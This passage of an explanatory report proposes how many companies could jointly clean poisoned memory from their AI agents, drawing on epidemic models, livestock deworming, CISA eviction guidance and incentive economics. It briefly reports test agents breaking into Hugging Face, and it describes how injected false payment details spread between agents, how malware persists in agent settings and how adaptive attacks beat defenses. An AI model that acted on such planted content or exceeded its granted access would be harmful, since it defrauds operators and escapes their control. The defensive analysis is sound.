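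CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, first to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups. After each stage the company waits and looks for crashes, false alarms and slowdowns, and it can withdraw the file if it finds any. Customers can also choose when and where to install it.

A short pilot before a joint cleanup would add fairly little work and delay. Suppose all forty companies are infected, two of them clean first, and the other 38 follow two days later. In the earlier model with $b = 0.1$, each pilot company has about a 17% chance of reinfection during those two days. On average, the pilot adds about a third of a cleanup, and the other companies stay infected for two more days.

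Two pilot companies would probably have caught CrowdStrike's error, since it could crash almost any computer with the affected software. They could easily miss a rarer fault. If a fault affects one company in ten, two randomly chosen pilots would miss it 81% of the time, and ten would miss it 35% of the time.

Lost memories are also harder to notice than crashed computers. An assistant that has lost a customer's delivery instructions seems fine until the customer orders something, perhaps weeks after the pilot. This risk is realistic because loss of good memories was the most common failure in *MemSecBench*. Companies should compare the memory before and after cleaning, which they can do on a disconnected copy, rather than wait for complaints.

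### Leaving some worms alive on purpose

Sheep farmers sometimes leave part of a flock untreated for worms to slow the spread of drug resistance. A drug kills mostly susceptible worms, so resistant ones produce much of the next generation. Susceptible worms survive in the untreated sheep, and their offspring dilute the resistant ones. The MSD Veterinary Manual describes it as current practice to treat only the animals that show a need. For one blood-sucking worm, farmers use a color chart to find anemic sheep and treat only those.

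In an example with invented numbers, a flock has 10,000 worms, spread evenly, and 1% of them are resistant. The drug kills 99% of the susceptible worms it reaches and none of the resistant ones.

| | Resistant survivors | Susceptible survivors | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every sheep | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| Leave 10% of sheep untreated | 100 | 1,079 | 8.5% |

The refuge keeps resistant worms rare, but leaves almost six times as many worms in total.

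The evidence that this works on farms is mixed. Höglund and Gustafsson (2023), in *Anthelmintic Treatment of Sheep and the Role of Parasites Refugia*, describe two New Zealand studies in which resistance increased when treated animals moved to pasture with few worms, and decreased when researchers preserved a refuge. The difference appeared in laboratory tests of the worms, but the drug's effect on egg counts hardly changed. An Australian trial found no faster resistance on clean pasture. In the UK, resistance has risen dramatically despite decades of advice to keep refuges. Höglund and Gustafsson suspect that the number of treatments with the same drug matters more.

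Refuges can also do harm or fail to help. *Evaluation of Extended-Release Eprinomectin Injectable and Doramectin Injectable* reports a cattle trial that left 5% of animals untreated, and the researchers suspect that those animals helped reinfect the others. A refuge is also useless if hardly any susceptible worms remain, and *High frequency of benzimidazole resistance alleles in trichostrongyloids from Austrian sheep flocks* suggests that this is true of one of the worm species it examined.

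A refuge makes little sense for poisoned text, whatever its value in treating sheep. In the example, 100 resistant worms survive whether or not the farmer leaves a refuge. The refuge helps because susceptible worms breed with the resistant ones, which keeps the drug useful against later generations. Poisoned notes don't breed, so leaving one that a cleanup tool could have found does nothing to weaken one that it missed.

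The selection problem does carry over, however. After a joint round with one rule, the entries that the rule misses survive in every company. The success rate, $q$, is zero for those entries, so no schedule will remove them. Attackers are also good at finding such gaps. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites tests by Nasr and colleagues of twelve defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. Attackers who could adapt to the defense beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time, although attack success was originally reported as close to zero for many of them.

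This is mainly an argument against sharing a single rule, and companies can clean up on the same date without sharing one. Each company could use two methods with different weaknesses, such as searching for the account number and deleting everything that came from the supplier's report. If each method misses 10% of entries independently, the two together miss 1%. Splitting the methods between companies would work less well, because any entry missed by a company's only method would survive there.

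If the companies all use the same rule, staggering the cleanup could make things worse. The attacker could learn which entries survived at the first company and reword the rest before the other 39 start.

### Losing the evidence

Deleting poisoned content can also delete the record of how it got in, and without that record an operator may leave the cause in place. Matsuoka describes malware from May 2026 that compromised about 323 packages on npm, a public library of code. The malware added a command to coding agents' settings that restarted it with each new session. A company that erased its agents' memories without investigating further would have left the command in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* cites a similar problem with SkillJack, an attack in which agents turn poisoned records into reusable skills. Deleting the original records left 80% of the skill-based attacks working.

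Simultaneous deletion adds to the loss because investigators can learn a lot by comparing companies. If the false account number first appears in March at 39 companies and in February at the fortieth, the fortieth company's records may show where it came from. With staggered cleanup, companies that have not yet started still have their evidence, if only by accident, while simultaneous deletion could destroy it everywhere.

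Each company can preserve evidence fairly easily by copying its agents' memory, retrieval store and logs before deleting anything. Matsuoka also recommends recording hashes, short fingerprints that show whether a file has changed, for startup files, skills and tool descriptions. Good records can show what agents did. After OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions over five days.

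The copies still contain the poison, and probably private customer information. Companies have to keep them where no agent can read them and nobody will restore them by mistake.

### The cost of waiting

In the 30-agent simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the infection reached about one new agent every two time steps. Across all the workflows, 96% to 100% of infected assistants also sent files to the attacker. An infected company that waits for a shared cleanup date may therefore lose confidential documents as well as infect others. In the earlier model with $b = 0.1$, the number of infected companies grows from five to about 15 out of forty in two weeks.

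A company that finds poisoned data should not leave it in place until the shared cleanup date. The wholesaler should remove the false note on the day it finds it and clean again with everyone else, even though this means doing some of the work twice. If a quarter of the other companies stay infected, its chance of reinfection in the two weeks between is about 30%, so the early cleanup will probably last until then.

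Waiting may also warn the attacker. Forty companies are unlikely to keep a date secret, and an attacker who learned it could send new poisoned reports the day after the cleanup. This seems plausible, though there appears to be no documented case of an attacker reacting to a planned cleanup of agents. Short notice would make a leak less likely, but it leaves less time for testing. Staggered cleanup also warns the attacker, who learns that someone has discovered the scheme when the first company rejects a payment to the false account. At that point, the other 39 companies may still be infected.

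### If agents become hard to infect

An operator can harden its agents, making them less likely to pick up poison or pass it on. If hardening keeps the reproduction number, $R$, below 1, the infection will die out without a shared cleanup date, and each operator can clean when convenient.

The required improvement may be modest. Early $R$ in the 30-agent simulations was 1.3 to 2.1, so preventing 23% to 52% of transmissions would have brought it below 1. Some defenses do much better in tests. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes MAPLE-Guard, which checks what agents save, retrieve and share through memory. It reduced attack success from 38.2% to 0.9% in one benchmark and from 34.7% to 0.2% in another. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a simple classifier caught every infected memory from the main attack but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

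*AgentWorm* models faster spread, and there the requirement is stricter. Let $k$ be the number of other agents each agent contacts per cycle, $p$ the chance that a contact transmits the infection, and $\gamma$ the share of infections that operators clear per cycle. Its threshold simplifies to

$$kp < \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

With five contacts and 5% of infections cleared per cycle, $p$ has to be below about 1%. If operators clear half of all infections per cycle, a $p$ of 20% is low enough. Hardening therefore reduces how often operators must clean but doesn't remove the need, because without cleaning, even a small daily risk of passing on an infection would eventually let infections accumulate.

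*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, points out that a tenfold drop in success per contact doesn't slow the spread if each agent reaches ten times as many others. It also notes that when all agents are alike, none are more resistant than the rest, which would otherwise help slow the spread.

Testing each kind of agent separately can also be misleading. Suppose an infected purchasing agent infects an average of 0.6 other purchasing agents and 0.5 sales agents, while an infected sales agent infects an average of 0.6 other sales agents and 0.5 purchasing agents. Neither kind could sustain the infection alone, but together they have an $R$ of 1.1. Matsuoka gives a similar example, also with invented numbers, in which isolating agents and limiting what they can save reduce $R$ from 1.092 to 0.381.

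Even an effective defense may go unused. According to Matsuoka, running agents in a sandbox, which restricts what they can change on the computer, completely stopped the infection chain in the *AgentWorm* tests. But none of the 82 public configurations in the same study had the sandbox switched on. Written warnings are easier to add, but the best of them reduced attack success only from 65% to 37%.

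Hardening may also become less effective as attackers improve. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's earlier models were highly vulnerable to its automated attacker. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI thinks it may never completely eliminate prompt injection. Hardening can still help, because $R$ can be below 1 even if some attacks succeed. But Wu and colleagues stress that $R$ has to be estimated for each deployment. An operator who measured it only once could easily miss a later rise.

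The most convincing reason not to organize a joint cleanup would be that operators can keep $R$ below 1 without one. They would still have to remove the poisoned notes already in memory, since a hardened assistant might follow an old one and pay the false account.

### Isolate together, delete in stages

Companies could avoid much of the risk by isolating suspect content first and deleting it later. On the same day, every company would stop its agents from saving new memories and from using or sharing suspect content. Each company would then test its cleanup on a copy, delete in stages, and let its agents save memories again once the results looked right.

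Matsuoka similarly recommends responding to a large attack by first cutting off agents' credentials, outside connections and synchronization, then preserving evidence and rebuilding, and finally restoring access step by step. Isolation can work before anyone knows exactly where the poison is. The recommendation is based on an analysis of possible attacks, and nobody seems to have tested it on independent fleets.

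Effective isolation brings $b$ close to zero, as the Emotet quarantine did, so companies can take two weeks to finish deletion. A company that finishes early can resume normal work as long as the others are still isolated or already clean. Companies that never joined the cleanup could still reinfect it.

Isolation largely answers the objections about faulty deletion and lost evidence, because mistakes show up on copies and the original content remains available. It also shortens the wait, since companies can isolate everything saved from outside documents since March without deciding which entries are false. This broad rule also catches reworded entries. But each company eventually has to decide what to delete, and any variant it misses will become active again when it releases the rest. If $R$ is already below 1, joint isolation would disrupt work for little benefit.

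Companies can reduce the disruption by limiting what agents may do with suspect entries instead of hiding them completely. For example, they could let an assistant read an old note as background but not use it to approve a payment. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* reports a test in which labels recording what each memory could authorize reduced unauthorized actions from 16.9% to zero. Success on permitted tasks barely changed, at about 40%. These labels would limit the damage but might not stop the spread, because the assistant could still copy the note into a document.

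Isolation can also fail everywhere at once. An overly broad rule could stop forty companies from paying their suppliers on the same morning. Isolation is reversible in principle, but recovery can still be slow. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update file in less than an hour and a half, yet staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. Before the shared day, each company should therefore practice releasing isolated content without relying on the agents that isolation restricts.

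## What would a joint cleanup consist of, step by step?

Nobody appears to have published a procedure for cleaning up compromised agents at many companies at once. The nearest established practice is eviction, where one organization removes an intruder from its whole network in a single planned operation.

### How one organization evicts an intruder

In December 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began responding to a break-in at several government agencies and companies. Russia's foreign intelligence service had hidden malicious code in Orion, a network-monitoring program made by SolarWinds. According to CISA's 2021 briefing for executives, *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, the intruders also collected sensitive data from some networks and left backdoors so they could return.

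CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) divides the work into three phases. An agency first works out where the intruders have been and which of its systems trust one another. It then disconnects its network from the internet for three to five days, removes the malware, rebuilds altered machines and replaces passwords. After reconnecting, it keeps watching for the intruders.

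CISA told agencies to complete every step in the order listed, because some steps fail if done out of order. For example, agencies had to reset the account behind a Windows network's login tickets twice, letting the first reset finish before starting the second. Order also matters in memory cleanup. If the wholesaler rewrites its monthly summaries before it corrects the supplier list, the false account number can end up in the new summaries. When CISA released a tool for building eviction plans in 2025, MeriTalk quoted an agency official as saying that organizations often get the order wrong.

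The main reason to clean everything in a single operation is that intruders usually keep several ways in. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) warn that intruders "can hop back into 'clean' areas" if removal is poorly organized. If the intruders have administrators' passwords, fixing one machine or account at a time probably won't get rid of them.

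Another reason is secrecy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in its 2016 recovery guide that starting too early may alert the intruder, who then changes tactics and becomes harder to find. IC3's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory by several security agencies, adds that a response on one victim's network may lead the intruders to hide better on other victims' networks.

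The argument about multiple entry points applies to agents with little change, since poisoned text also survives anywhere responders didn't check. Secrecy matters less because a false note won't change in response to an investigation, although the attacker who wrote it might notice one. This advice seems to come from responders' experience rather than from trials.

CISA gave agencies until July 16, 2021, nine weeks after it published the guidance, to evict the intruders, or 90 days after they discovered later activity by the intruders. It did not ask agencies to act on the same day. The precedent therefore supports one coordinated operation inside each organization much more strongly than a shared date across organizations.

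### A procedure for many companies

The procedure below is an original proposal based partly on this guidance, and nobody has tested it. It assumes that the companies isolate suspect content together, delete it in stages, and have a coordinator. Each company keeps control of its own agents throughout.

| Step | Who acts | What they share | Sign that the step is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm and describe the poisoned content | The company that found it | What the content claims and where it came from | An independent source confirms that the claim is false |
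| 2. Share a way to recognize it | The coordinator | A description for people and search terms for software | Each company's search finds a harmless test entry |
| 3. List stores and exchange routes | Each company | Its most widely read shared documents and its trading partners in the group | Every agent, store and backup has a named person responsible |
| 4. Close the entry route | Each company | The sender, file or skill to block | A harmless test message sent the same way leaves nothing in memory |
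| 5. Agree on the timing | The coordinator and all companies | A deadline for stopping, a deadline for finishing, and phone numbers | Each company has confirmed, or is on a list of those that haven't |
| 6. Stop memory writes and exchanges | Each company | The time it stopped | Its agents fail to save or send a test note |
| 7. Purge | Each company, after a small pilot | Any faults in the cleanup method | Every store on the list has an entry in the cleanup log |
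| 8. Verify | Each company and a partner | The number of stores checked and copies found | Two different search methods find nothing |
| 9. Reconnect in order | Pairs of companies that have passed | Their test results | A trial exchange leaves no poisoned content in either company |
| 10. Watch | All companies | The date and source of any return | An agreed period passes without one |
| 11. Repeat if necessary | All companies, starting with those that missed the last round | Results of the last round | Checks find nothing, and no infected partner remains |

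### Describing the poison without spreading it

The wholesaler should begin by calling the supplier, on a phone number it already had, to confirm that the new bank details are false. Otherwise forty companies might delete a true notice. Under NIST's recovery guide, responders should go further only once they have a basic idea of what the attacker wants and high confidence about how the attacker stays in the system. Here the attacker wants payments, and the false bank details survive in the agents' memories, summaries and shared files.

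The warning to the other companies could spread the infection. If the wholesaler emails them the false sentence, assistants that read incoming mail may save it. Even a warning to ignore claims that the supplier has changed banks could be summarized as "the supplier has changed banks." So people should warn other people by phone or through a channel that no agent can read. CISA also required separate channels, but its reason was that intruders might be reading the victims' messages.

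A useful warning would contain:

- a plain description of the claim, so that people can recognize paraphrases;
- the report's sender, date and file name, because deleting by source worked best in Munirathinam's comparison;
- the file's hash, which finds only exact copies;
- the last four digits of the false account number, which are enough for a search but not for a payment.

Four digits will occasionally match an unrelated account. A company with 2,000 unrelated account numbers on file should expect about 0.2 false matches if their endings are random, so a person can check each one. If the attacker sent some companies a different account number, searching for the four digits won't find it, and those companies will have to rely on the description of the claim.

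### Finding the stores and closing the entry route

Incomplete lists are probably the biggest risk at this stage. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025) warns that after a superficial search, an incident can continue indefinitely on systems that nobody is monitoring.

Agents on personal devices are especially easy to miss. An employee may run OpenClaw on a home laptop and connect it to the company's shared folders. The company may have no right to inspect the laptop, but it can block the agent's access to the folders until the employee shows that the agent's memory is clean.

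CISA addressed a similar problem with remote workers' computers, which were not always on when updates went out. It suggested "jailing" them in a small, separate part of the network until they were updated. If a company does the same with agents, an agent on a laptop that stays off all weekend can't bring the false number back on Monday.

The list should also show how many people and agents read each shared document. *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggests screening widely shared files first, because this may prevent much of the spread with less effort. The wholesaler's supplier list belongs near the top. So do the files that agents load in every session, since the infections Papadopoulos and colleagues tested spread mostly through such a file. Companies should correct all of these before they clean individual assistants, because an assistant that opens a poisoned list after its cleanup will probably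 need to be cleaned again.

A company can close the entry route by sending the attacker's mail to a holding folder. Rejecting the mail would also work, but the error message might warn the attacker. If the attack relies on an outside service, the company can restrict uploads to an approved list of servers or ask the user before an agent sends a file somewhere new. The attacker may still switch to another address, so agents should save nothing from outside documents until the round is over.

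### Stopping in different time zones

The companies can stop their agents at different times, as long as the last one stops before the first one reconnects. Once a company's agents can't save anything, other companies' agents can't reinfect them. The very short window calculated earlier therefore matters mainly for companies that can't stop their agents.

The coordinator can set a deadline for stopping the agents instead of a start time. Suppose the deadline is 20:00 UTC on a Friday in December, which is 8 p.m. in London, 3 p.m. in New York and 5 a.m. on Saturday in Tokyo. The Tokyo office can stop its agents at the end of its own Friday, 12 hours early, and the only drawback is a slightly longer interruption.

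Unread mail is a greater danger than late starters. A customer in New York could send a poisoned schedule on Friday morning, and the wholesaler's assistant could open it the following Wednesday. Each company therefore has to screen everything that arrived before or during the stop and that its agents haven't read.

Five days, the upper end of CISA's range, seems a reasonable limit for the whole stop. People would have to do some of the agents' work by hand during that time. A company that needed longer would stay isolated while the others resumed. CISA let an organization leave part of its network connected if it could reliably identify everything the intruders had compromised. A company with good provenance records could similarly stop only some of its agents, but dormant entries make this risky for everyone else.

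### Purging and checking

Each company's choice of purge technique depends on what it knows about the source of the compromise and how much useful memory it can do without. Two companies should try the purge first and report any faults before the others delete anything.

Some companies' memory software won't be able to restore an earlier version, so they can't easily undo a bad purge. They should copy the memory beforehand, hide doubtful entries instead of deleting them, and go last. If their software can't hide entries either, they may have to wipe the memory and reload documents that someone has checked. They have time for this during the stop because nobody can reinfect them while they wait.

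To verify the cleanup, a company should inspect the stores directly rather than rely on its agents' reports. Correcting or deleting a bad entry counts as cleanup, as in *MemSecBench*, so a note that now gives the right account number can stay.

An outside check would be valuable because a company that wants to reconnect has a reason to overlook problems. US government agencies have to submit completed checklists, which CISA reviews before it closes an incident. Forty independent companies have no such reviewer, but they could check each other in pairs. Each company would write ten harmless false notes for its partner to hide in a copy of the partner's own memory. The partner's cleanup staff, who don't know what the notes say, would then have to find them. Neither company would see the other's confidential data. The exercise tests only the search method, so each company would still need to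 inspect its real memory stores.

### When may a company reconnect?

A company is ready to reconnect its agents when it meets five conditions:

- Two different methods find no copy of the false claim in any listed store.
- It has screened the mail and files that accumulated during the stop.
- It has checked its backups or labeled them unsafe to restore.
- Every participating company has stopped its agents or finished its cleanup.
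- A named manager accepts the remaining risk.

The last condition follows CISA, which made reconnection depend on senior leaders' confidence in the work. It also gives staff someone to turn to when a department wants its assistant back early.

The agents can then resume in stages. They start by reading the company's own corrected documents, and save new memories once that has gone well. Next they exchange files with other companies that have passed, and then with everyone else. Permission to make payments should come last. Any two companies that have passed can exchange files without waiting for the slowest member. The wholesaler should get a second outside check before it reconnects, because a copy that survives there could reach more companies than a copy anywhere else.

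### Forty companies, five of which do not answer

The coordinator calls all forty companies, and 35 agree to take part. It needs a rule about whom to call next at the other five. When staff don't respond to an incident, NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which NIST replaced in 2025, suggests calling again, waiting perhaps 15 minutes, and then trying successively higher managers until someone answers. Between companies, a day might be more realistic than 15 minutes. The coordinator could also ask the wholesaler's buyers and salespeople, who probably know someone at each of the five.

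Some of the five may not use agents, but until the coordinator knows, the others should treat all five as infected. They can still do business with the five. Their staff can read documents from the five, and software screens each document before an agent sees it. The agents save nothing from these documents and never use payment details in them. Staff should start new email threads with the five, since replies in old threads may quote the false number.

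This could fail if one of the 35 companies forwards a document from the five, because the document then appears to come from a clean company. Participants therefore need to label documents from the five or leave them out of shared folders.

The earlier model shows roughly how much the screening matters. Suppose all forty companies are infected at the start and $b = 0.1$. Suppose also that the purge works at 90% of the 35 companies that take part, and that verification catches 80% of the failures, which the companies then fix. On average, $35 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.7$ participating companies are still infected when they reconnect.

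Let $x$ be the number infected among the 35, and $f$ the share of infections from the five that gets past the screening. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = b\,(x+5f)\,\frac{35-x}{39},$$

where 39 is the number of other companies that each one deals with. The table shows averages for three policies.

| Treatment of documents from the five | Infected after 7 days | Infected after 14 days | Days until 10% of the 35 are infected |
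|---|---|---|---|
| No screening ($f = 1$) | 5.2 | 11.5 | 5 |
| Screening stops 90% of infections ($f = 0.1$) | 1.7 | 3.4 | 14 |
| Agents receive nothing from the five ($f = 0$) | 1.3 | 2.3 | 19 |

Without screening, a third of the participants are infected again within two weeks, which wastes much of the cleanup work. Good screening achieves most of what a complete ban would, while letting the agents keep handling documents from the five. Even a ban doesn't prevent reinfection, because participants whose cleanups failed also spread the infection.

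With good screening and a limit of 10%, a second round is due on day 14. The limit is a matter of judgment, since a lower one means fewer companies get infected between rounds but requires more frequent rounds. The companies should schedule the second round before the first one starts, while they are still paying attention.

A check on day 7 would show whether the plan is working. It should find about two infected companies if the screening is good and about five if it is useless. Finding four or more would be a reason to run the second round immediately, although numbers this small vary a lot by chance. The group could cancel the second round if checks on days 7 and 14 found no infections and the five had turned out to be clean or to have no agents.

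If purging and verification together succeeded 98% of the time, a second round on day 14 would reduce the average from 3.4 infected companies to about 0.07. But if the five were still infected, the average would return to 10% of the group in about three weeks, so the companies would need another round about that often. If the five joined the second round, an average of 0.17 of the forty companies would remain infected. There would be about an 84% chance that the infection was gone altogether, assuming cleanups fail independently. The coordinator should therefore keep calling the five after the first round.

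All these dates depend on $b$, which nobody has measured. At $b = 0.01$, each would be ten times later, and the companies could delay the second round until day 140. They can improve their estimate of $b$ by recording when and how each infection returns.

### How long should the companies keep watching?

A short quiet period is weak evidence that the infection is gone. In the smaller workflows in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 90% of the delays between hops were three time steps or less, but one line of infection in a larger workflow paused for over 20 steps, roughly seven times as long. By that ratio, companies that usually read shared documents within a week should probably watch for about two months. A company whose agents use certain documents only for quarterly reports would have to watch them for longer.

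During this time, each company should search its memory for the false claim every week and report any reappearance and the document it came from. If the claim returns several times from the same document, the company that owns the document can correct it without waiting for another round. If the claim returns from an unknown source, that would mean the original list was incomplete, and the companies would need to go back to step 3 before purging again.

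The group can finish without inspecting every old backup. NIST's recovery guide says complete recovery may be impractical, and allows an organization to stop once it has controls that automatically detect any remaining affected systems. The forty companies could use software that searches each backup for the false account number before anyone restores it.

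## Who could organize a joint cleanup, and why would operators take part?

A joint cleanup needs a coordinator and the agreement of most of the forty companies. Each company would give up staff time, several days of its assistants' help and perhaps some of the assistants' useful memories. Part of the benefit would go to its trading partners, because its assistants would no longer infect their agents.

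### Why each company's decision depends on the others

Economists call this kind of problem interdependent security. In the standard example, from Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2003), an airline screens its own passengers' bags but can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't.

Suppose an unprotected company has a probability $p$ of suffering a loss $L$ directly, and an unprotected partner passes the loss on with probability $q$. The loss can happen only once, and protection stops only the direct kind. Protection is then worth $pL$ if the partner is also protected, but only

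$$p(1-q)L$$

if it isn't. If the cost lies between these two amounts, each company should protect itself only if the other does. They can get stuck with neither doing so, although both would be better off if both did.

The earlier model produces the same trap for cleanup. Suppose all forty companies are infected, $b = 0.1$, and $m$ of them clean perfectly on the same day while the rest stay infected. If the companies don't screen documents or clean again, the average participant stays clean for about

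$$\frac{39}{bm}\,\ln\frac{40}{40-m}$$

days, as long as $m$ is below 40. In the table, each clean day saves a company $500, an invented figure.

| Companies that clean | Average clean days in the next 90 | Value to each participant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $5,000 |
| 20 | 14 | $6,800 |
| 30 | 18 | $9,000 |
| 35 | 23 | $11,600 |
| 39 | 37 | $18,400 |
| 40 | 90 | $45,000 |

If a cleanup costs $10,000, it pays for itself only when at least 33 companies take part. A company that expects 20 participants would be right to refuse, even though everyone would gain if all 40 joined. The coordinator could therefore ask for promises that take effect only once 33 companies have signed.

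An infected company can't rely on the others' cleanup, because cleaning their memories doesn't remove the poisoned entries from its own. A company that believes it is clean is more tempted to free-ride. It benefits from its partners' cleanup and sees no reason to pay for a search of its own stores, which may contain a dormant entry. If one such company is infected and stays out of the joint cleanup, the other 39 lose an average of 53 clean days each, worth about $1 million in total. Screening that stops 90% of infections from that company would recover less than half of the loss, so the others would do better to pay for its cleanup.

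### Deworming in Kenya

The best-known evidence that treating some people also protects others comes from western Kenya, where a charity introduced deworming at 75 primary schools in stages, starting in 1998. In *Worms*, Miguel and Kremer (2004) compared schools treated early with schools still waiting. Serious infections fell among untreated pupils in the treated schools and among pupils at other schools up to six kilometers away. Miguel and Kremer concluded that these benefits to others were large enough to justify giving the drugs away.

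A 2015 reanalysis by Aiken, Davey and colleagues corrected the original code, which had mistakenly counted pupils at only the twelve nearest schools. The benefit to schools within three kilometers remained, but the benefit between three and six kilometers was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The combined effect of neighboring schools on attendance was also no longer statistically significant. Miguel and Kremer replied that the estimate for the more distant schools was too imprecise to be worth including. There is still fairly good evidence that treatment reduces worms nearby, but much weaker evidence about how far the benefit extends.

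The findings on take-up are more useful to anyone recruiting companies. In *The Illusion of Sustainability* (2007), Kremer and Miguel report that take-up was about 75% where the drugs were free and below 20% at the schools chosen at random to start charging about 30 cents per child. Asking people beforehand whether they planned to take the drugs made no difference to take-up. Families with more friends at schools treated early were less likely to accept treatment, perhaps because they had learned that the private benefit was modest and that worms came back.

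A company deciding whether to join a cleanup differs from a Kenyan parent, and its losses from fraud may be much larger. But early participants could discourage others in the same way, by reporting that their assistants lost customers' preferences and were reinfected within weeks. The results also suggest that someone should provide the search tools and outside help for free, and that a verbal promise to take part may not mean much.

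### Who can clean, and who can only ask?

| Possible organizer | Whom it can reach | Can it change an operator's store? | What it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Its customers | Only if it hosts the memory | Text that passes through its models, as far as contracts let it look |
| Maker of agent or memory software | Operators that install its updates | If it hosts the memory, or through an update the operator accepts | Where its software keeps entries and copies |
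| Cloud host | Customers that use its servers | It can often pause or copy a store, but usually has no right to edit the contents | Which stores exist, but little about what they mean |
| National cyber agency | Potentially everyone, through public warnings | Usually only on government systems | Reports from victims and intelligence services |
| Industry sharing body | Its members | No | What its members report |

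Model providers may notice an attack first, because many companies' requests pass through the same systems. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic's monitoring detected an attack carried out mostly by AI. A false account number would be harder to spot. The forty companies also probably use several providers, so no single provider would see the whole group's requests.

The makers of agent software are better placed to help with the search. OpenClaw's developers, for instance, could release a tool that searches every folder where the framework saves memory. It could run on the operator's own machine and let the operator decide what to do with each entry. The tool would reach operators no industry body has heard of, but only if they install it.

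Cloud hosts have the most physical control over memory stores on their servers. They could help a customer isolate its agents' memory, preserve a copy and restore service later. Editing the memory themselves would be riskier, because a host can't tell, for example, whether a supplier has really changed banks.

National agencies and information-sharing bodies mostly have to ask operators to take part. Governments can go further by using their police and courts, as they did to remove Emotet, but that operation targeted a recognizable program. An industry body has less power but may already know whom to call. It is probably the best coordinator for forty companies in one trade, with software makers supplying the tools.

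### Guidance and institutions in 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the closest thing to official international advice. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA (2026) announced its release on May 1. The six agencies list memory among the components attackers can exploit and advise operators to log how agents use it. They also want agents to consider how trustworthy a source is.

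The agencies recommend keeping versions of a system so that operators can return it to "known-good agent behaviours" when it becomes unpredictable. This may not help the wholesaler, whose assistant may behave normally until it pays the wrong account. Rolling back the agent's software or settings could also leave its memory untouched. Their more useful advice is to require human approval before high-impact actions, including deleting critical records, and to hold any request to delete logs until someone has reviewed it. These rules would help preserve evidence during a purge.

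The document advises organizations to write and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent, and to share useful intelligence with trusted partners. It covers the risk that one compromised agent can spread false information to others, but its recovery advice is addressed to a single organization, and it doesn't explain how several operators should clean up together.

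The agencies refer readers to a playbook that CISA published in January 2025, after two exercises in 2024 in which officials and company staff talked through invented AI security incidents. *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) describes the playbook as covering the voluntary exchange of information about threats and defenses, and what CISA might do with that information. Neither exercise appears to have tested a cleanup of poisoned memory across companies. Testing one in a similar exercise would be a fairly cheap next step.

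A dedicated body for sharing information about AI threats was still only planned at the last public update. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the White House cyber office are responsible for setting it up. In February 2026 a CISA official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). No one appears to have announced since then that the center has opened.

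IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* proposes using the information-sharing centers that industries already have. IT-ISAC is one of those centers, so it has a stake in the proposal. Still, the idea makes sense for a joint cleanup, because a wholesaler's trading partners are more likely to belong to their own industry's center than to one for AI companies.

A newer program, Gold Eagle, is operating but has a different purpose. The White House (2026) launched it in July as a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, run with the Treasury, CISA and the defense department. Developers of open-source AI models are also taking part, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Gold Eagle could in principle pass on a warning about a flaw in memory software, but a false sentence stored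 in forty memories is not a software flaw, and a patch would not remove it.

Gold Eagle also coordinates repairs without ordering companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to fix first.

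CISA would be the obvious American agency to convene companies, but it is weaker than it was. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had been absent from public discussion of the new task force. However, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to make CISA the lead agency for protecting the AI industry.

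### Rivals acting on one day: the DNS patch of July 2008

Competing companies have coordinated a security release before without being ordered to. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. Servers called resolvers save these addresses temporarily and reuse them. The flaw gave attackers a fast way to make a resolver save a false address, which could send the resolver's users to an attacker's website. This is called cache poisoning, and it resembles the poisoning of an agent's memory.

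Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, who ran the nonprofit behind the most common DNS software, about the flaw. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) recounts that Vixie understood it within a minute and asked Kaminsky never to repeat it over an unsecured cell phone. On March 31 they met with government officials and engineers from companies including Cisco and Microsoft, some of whom had boarded planes without knowing what the flaw was.

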